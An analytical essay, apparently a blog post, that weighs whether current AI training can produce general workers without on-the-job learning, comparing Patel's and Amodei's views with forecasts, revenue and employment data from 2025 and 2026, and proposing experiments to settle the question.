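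He starts by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet can't practise law, and he sees little evidence that reinforcement learning produces general skill. That is too strong, because in the experiments on transfer, practising maths made a small model much better at programming and conversation. But those gains were partial, and the weaker claim that most skills need some practice of their own would be enough for his argument.

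Reed then argues that AI companies lack the material for such practice. The web is full of writing about negotiation, management and war, but it contains few records of people doing these things step by step. He compares training on this writing to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. He says Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is the work itself. Companies could collect better records of other jobs, Reed says, but they would need customers willing to share them.

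His next premise is that better sample efficiency wouldn't help. He writes that even an improvement of several orders of magnitude is useless if there is no relevant data. That is true, but the system lacks relevant data only until it starts work.

Suppose a skill takes $D$ examples to learn and a workplace supplies $r$ a week, so learning takes $D/r$ weeks. If $D$ is a million and $r$ is 50, that is 20,000 weeks, or about 385 years. To learn the skill sooner, a company would have to pool data from thousands of workplaces, which is the slow spread through the economy that Reed predicts. If a better method cut $D$ to 100, one workplace would supply enough data in two weeks. A more efficient learner would still need experience outside the data centre, but it may not need much before it is useful.

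Reed's own example supports this. He spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours and that he rarely plays, but his plan is usually worthless five minutes in. A player who learned well from each game might need only a few more games, and no amount of planning at home would replace them. Patel starts from the same shortage of real-world data but reaches the opposite conclusion about efficiency. In his essay on learning on the job for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that AI needs to learn from less data because that data is scarce.

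Efficiency helps less where results arrive slowly. A candidate who learns brilliantly from elections still has to wait for the next one.

Simulation is the other way to get around the shortage, and Reed gives two reasons why it would fail. First, the researchers couldn't tell whether the simulation was teaching the right thing. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept, and software is much easier to grade than a presidential campaign. His second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers will pay for depends on preferences they reveal only by buying things, so the information a simulator would need doesn't exist until a product is on sale.

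The argument about customers is convincing for new products but much less so for bookkeeping, where the rules are known. Even in markets, a simulation could prepare an agent for ordinary problems, so that it would have to learn only the surprises on the job. Some developers of self-driving cars have used simulators this way.

Forethought argues that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Each step might take 50% longer, but if the steps were already getting shorter, they would continue to do so. Steps of 12, 6 and 3 months would become 18, 9 and 4.5. This depends on the delay shrinking along with the step. If every step had to wait an extra year for results from real customers, the same steps would take 24, 18 and 15 months, and no later step could take less than a year. Reed's examples mostly involve delays that don't shrink.

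### Testing a new way of learning inside a data centre

The plan could still work despite these objections if automated researchers looked for a general learning method instead of trying to teach their systems politics or management. The systems could then learn those skills later. Reed asks how the researchers would know which method was better without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which he points out evolution had.

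Sample efficiency is fairly simple to measure. Researchers can withhold existing material from a model, then test how much the model learns from a small part of it. Kim and colleagues' pretraining experiments, ARC-AGI-3 and Continual Learning Bench already measure learning in different ways. All of these run inside a data centre, so automated researchers could run them repeatedly.

Automated researchers might also be misled by their experiments. In tests by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, for example, self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning in the larger models but not in the smallest. A researcher who tried it only on the smallest model, to save money, would have rejected a good method. And a method chosen because it learns games, code and web text quickly might still be poor at learning from a colleague's hints.

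Testing whether an agent still remembers after months what it learned is harder than testing whether it learns quickly. Researchers could replay six months of a firm's messages and documents to an agent in an afternoon and then question it, but the people in those records can't answer the agent's questions or react to its mistakes. Somebody has to employ the agent for six months to find out whether it becomes a good colleague, and running more copies doesn't shorten the test.

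## What each view predicts and what has been observed

Nobody has published a test in which an AI agent held a job for six months alongside a new employee, so for now we have to judge the dispute by predictions that are easier to check. Much of the usual evidence doesn't help, because both sides expected it. For example, in his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel forecast more impressive models and much higher revenue without AGI, so neither counts against his view.

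### Predictions on which the two views differ

Amodei and other optimists think practice on enough checkable tasks, together with learning in the context window, will produce a general worker. Patel argued in 2025 that people will have to build skills into models in advance until someone finds a better way for them to learn. He now thinks automated researchers may find one within a few years. If they did, models would start learning on the job, and his diagnosis of current training would still have been right. The predictions below therefore apply only to models that companies train roughly as they do today.

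| Observation | If practice is enough | If a way of learning is missing | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made tasks a finished model needs to reach a fixed standard in a field it hasn't practised | Far fewer with each generation | About as many as before | No company publishes the number |
| One agent's work in week ten of a job, compared with week one | Keeps improving, much as a new employee's does | Improves at first, then levels off | No published test; much shorter tests show modest gains |
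| Work that nobody can replay, such as running a company | Follows maths and coding after a short delay | Falls further behind them | Office work is improving but lags; little evidence on long projects |
| Environments that companies buy as models improve | Fewer for each new profession | As many for each new profession | Spending is large, but its breakdown is secret |
| Share of a job an agent does without custom setup | Rises quickly in most jobs | Rises mainly in software | Rising fast at Anthropic; other firms still buy customised systems |

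If broad practice works, a company should need much less training material for the fiftieth profession it covers than for the fifth. Total spending on environments would be a poor test of this. Amodei told Patel that the aim is variety, not coverage of every possible skill, so he could keep buying environments for years without contradicting himself.

Optimists can accept that training itself is wasteful, as Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next paradigm*, so the table counts the tasks a finished model needs in an unfamiliar field.

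Patel doubts that training has become much more efficient. In June, *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) suggested that companies had mostly widened and improved their data instead. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, later compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In November, Patel said that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But most of the data improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without help from doctors or lawyers. The result supports his view that data drives progress, but not his view that progress depends on experts. The comparison doesn't cover the later training stages, where companies use most of their expert material.

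The evidence on custom setup is mixed. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic's staff know the model unusually well, and much of their work is code.

Other firms seem to need more preparation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* summarises a report that OpenAI is building a data platform called Athena so that its agents guess less about business data. A company would set shared definitions, agents would document further rules, and other agents would reuse them. At least one customer had found OpenAI's data analysis agent too inaccurate. A new analyst would also need some of this setup, such as an explanation of what the firm means by an "active customer", so a fair measure would count only the setup that an employee wouldn't need.

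### How earlier forecasts have done

Patel expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and start-ups have done so. One of them, Trajectory, updates its models weekly and leaves them unchanged in between, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*. Trajectory wants its product to improve without customers needing engineers to keep troubleshooting it. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey.

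Another start-up, Engram, launched in 2026 with $98 million in funding. Its founders include inventors of Cartridges, a technique that AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes. Software generates practice conversations about a collection of documents and uses them to train a compact version of the cache that a model would normally build by reading the whole collection. Later requests reuse the compact cache. The technique is somewhere between keeping notes and changing the model's weights. Engram is still developing agents for Notion and models for Harvey, and its work with Microsoft 365 is a pilot.

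So Patel was right that 2026 would bring early versions, although he had expected them from the leading labs. It is too soon to judge his forecast that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. His forecast of revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030 looks cautious, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in July 2026.

Patel's disagreement with two Anthropic researchers about computer use is nearly settled. In 2025 Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an agent to do their taxes, and it would find the receipts, email people for missing invoices and file the form. Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was too early, and gave even odds of a similar milestone for a small business by 2028. The best agents still finish fewer than half of the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*,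 according to published scores, so Douglas and Bricken were probably too optimistic. If agents keep improving at the current rate, Patel's date may prove too late.

Some forecasts came true without settling the debate. Amodei predicted in 2023 that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had happened but said he had expected such a system to automate large parts of office work. He also wrote that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

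Patel defends changing the definition of AGI after surprises like these, since they show that jobs involve more than he realised. He expects to change it again in 2030, and to say then that models still need "X, Y, and Z". This is reasonable, but if he adds a requirement after every milestone, no result could count against his view. Both sides should therefore agree in advance on what a result would mean.

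In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The table shows some of the results. METR's time horizon is the time a person needs to do tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
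| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue rate | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
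| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most forecasters did, but still greatly underestimated it. Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. But Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

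The forecasts were therefore furthest off on checkable work and closest on the economy as a whole, which fits Patel's view of where this training helps. In December 2025 he wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. His claim about usefulness has held up less well. If revenue measures usefulness, AI has become useful faster than *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, predicted.

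"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. Respondents expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on the original OSWorld, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's panel expected 32% on FrontierMath a year later than these respondents expected 40%, so not all forecasters made his panel's error.

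Changes in people's timelines are weaker evidence than these results, because timelines move in both directions. By June 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an intelligence explosion a year later, to 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected superintelligence in 2027.

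That month, Kokotajlo discussed his forecasts with Ege Erdil of Mechanize in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed. Since he expects these achievements and still has long timelines, they wouldn't settle the dispute. Measuring how many hours of play a model needs to master an unfamiliar game would reveal more about how it learns.

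### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Patel dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that capable models bring in less revenue than people expect because new technology takes time to spread. He argues that firms hire capable strangers all the time, and quotes Steven Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who find useful work soon after they arrive. An AI as able as a person should be even easier to take on, because it could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Hiring people is also risky because employers struggle to tell who is good, whereas a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can use as many as it likes. Patel concludes that firms would already spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do what knowledge workers do.

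Amodei answered in February 2026 with the example of Claude Code. A developer at a large company can install it as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Start-ups and large companies buy the same model, so the model's lack of ability can't explain most of the delay, unless it is much worse at large companies' code.

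Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out that hiring is easy because firms have employment contracts, references and established ways to hold people responsible for mistakes. Firms are still working out who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and a fault in one copy of a model is probably in every copy.

But the delays Amodei describes last months, so they can't explain why firms spend hundreds of times less on AI than on wages, and he doesn't claim they do. He told Patel that we are not "basically at AGI" and that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. They disagree mainly about what would happen once it did. Amodei thinks trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most, while Patel expects AI workers to spread much more easily than human ones.

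Use of coding agents can grow quickly when nobody has to negotiate a purchase, as it did among OpenAI's own researchers. According to Patel's November essay, the heaviest-using 10% went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At 250 working days a year, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million. Both men could cite this, because the researchers face few of the usual obstacles and do the kind of work models are best at.

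### What revenue can show

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times less than the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn.

That was an exaggeration. Anthropic ended 2025 with revenue at an annual rate of $9–10 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That puts its annual rate in the third quarter of 2025 at about $14 billion. The two companies' combined rate was therefore around $24 billion, and 10,000 times that is $240 trillion, while Patel himself estimates that wages worldwide total more than $50 trillion.

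A widely reported figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. Axios reported the correction in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). The rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion from September gives $115 billion, which is still above the superforecasters' $90 billion. The table compares revenue in both years with all wages and with $20 trillion, an illustrative figure for knowledge work.

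| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $24 billion | $115 billion |
| $20 trillion divided by revenue | 830 (2.9 orders of magnitude) | 170 (2.2) |
| $50 trillion divided by revenue | 2,100 (3.3 orders of magnitude) | 430 (2.6) |

So the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than four, and it shrank almost fivefold in about a year. Anthropic grew faster than Amodei's trend of tenfold growth a year, which would have taken it from $10 billion in January to about $56 billion by the end of September.

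The ratio is a poor measure of ability, though, because AI is cheaper than labour. If an agent did a $60,000 job for $3,000 a year, it would replace a worker but add only $3,000 to AI revenue. Even AI that automated all knowledge work might earn far less than $20 trillion if competition kept prices low.

Fast revenue growth is consistent with both views. Optimists see revenue rising steeply towards trillions of dollars. Patel can answer that much of the money comes from skills that every customer needs, above all programming, and that AI companies can train into models in advance. He forecast hundreds of billions without AGI and thinks reaching trillions will require something more. Amodei said that existing methods could produce trillions even without continual learning. Trillions in revenue from models that don't learn on the job would contradict Patel's claim, while $300 billion would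 be consistent with what both men said.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue more narrowly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to help estimate when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They wanted an alternative to METR's time horizon because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company would make that choice. Revenue is reasonable evidence for this because companies pay for coding agents that work, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on knowledge of a particular firm.

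### Adoption and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share is over 60%. Patel could say that models are most capable in these industries, and Amodei could say that these firms are used to buying software, so the higher share doesn't help much in deciding between their views.

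Frequency of use is more informative. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, we would expect that share to rise as more firms finished introducing AI. But the survey doesn't show how large the effects were, and they could be growing at the firms that reported them.

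Employment figures may show an early effect of AI. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall from trend comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

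The decline began long before agents could do much office work, so AI can't explain all of it. A drop in hiring would also fit both views. Firms might be keeping experienced staff because those people know things that models can't learn, or because it's easiest to start by replacing new hires. Patel's 2025 estimate that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear applied only if AI progress stopped, so these figures can't test it.

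### Experiments that would decide more

A long placement would test on-the-job learning directly. Researchers could find 75 similar jobs that people do entirely in text, such as editing company newsletters, and randomly assign 25 to new employees, 25 to agents with fixed weights, and 25 to the same agents with nightly training on their own firm's work. Both kinds of agent would have notes and a long context, and nobody would upgrade the underlying model for six months.

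Each week, editors who didn't know who had done the work would score samples from every job. Supervisors would record how long they spent on corrections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

jobs in each group. With 25 jobs, they could detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large but would matter to an employer. At $60,000 a year, the 25 employees would cost $750,000 for six months, a small sum for a leading AI company.

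At the end, the researchers would give each agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model and to a newly hired editor. Any drop in quality would show how much the agent had learned that never reached its notes. The main results would have fairly clear meanings:

- If agents with fixed weights improve as much as the employees, Patel should accept that context can replace learning in the weights for this job.
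- If only the retrained agents keep up, Amodei should accept that context isn't enough, and Patel that one workplace supplies enough data.
- If both kinds of agent level off after a few weeks while people keep improving, the existing methods for storing experience are not enough.
- If agents with fixed weights start out better than the employees are after six months, this job doesn't need human-like learning, as Greenblatt would expect of many jobs.

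Only an AI company could run a good test of whether broad practice teaches models to learn. It would list 20 professions, choose ten at random and exclude all tasks for those ten when training its next three models. It would then count how many expert-made tasks each finished model needed to reach a fixed standard in the excluded professions.

Suppose the first model needs 1,000 practice tasks to learn to prepare insurance claims well. If the next two models need 100 and then 10, Patel should accept that models are becoming much better learners without a new method. If they need 900 and then 800, Amodei should accept that practice in other professions has done little to improve learning. Better pretraining could also reduce the number of tasks needed, so the company should train a second version of each model without the environments for the other ten professions. Comparing the two versions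 would show how much that practice helped.

The hardest claim to test is that practice in simulations prepares agents for work that can't be rerun. Researchers could test it by giving 150 new online shops the same starting money and letting them trade with real customers for a year. People would run 50 of the shops, agents that had practised in thousands of simulated shops would run 50, and copies of the same model without that practice would run the other 50.

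If the practised agents earned most of what the people did and far more than the unpractised copies, Patel should accept that simulators can teach more of a founder's job than he thought. If the practised agents did much better in simulation but no better with real customers, optimists should accept that the practice hadn't transferred. A few very successful shops could skew the average profit, so the researchers should compare the median shop in each group and decide before the year begins how large a difference would count.
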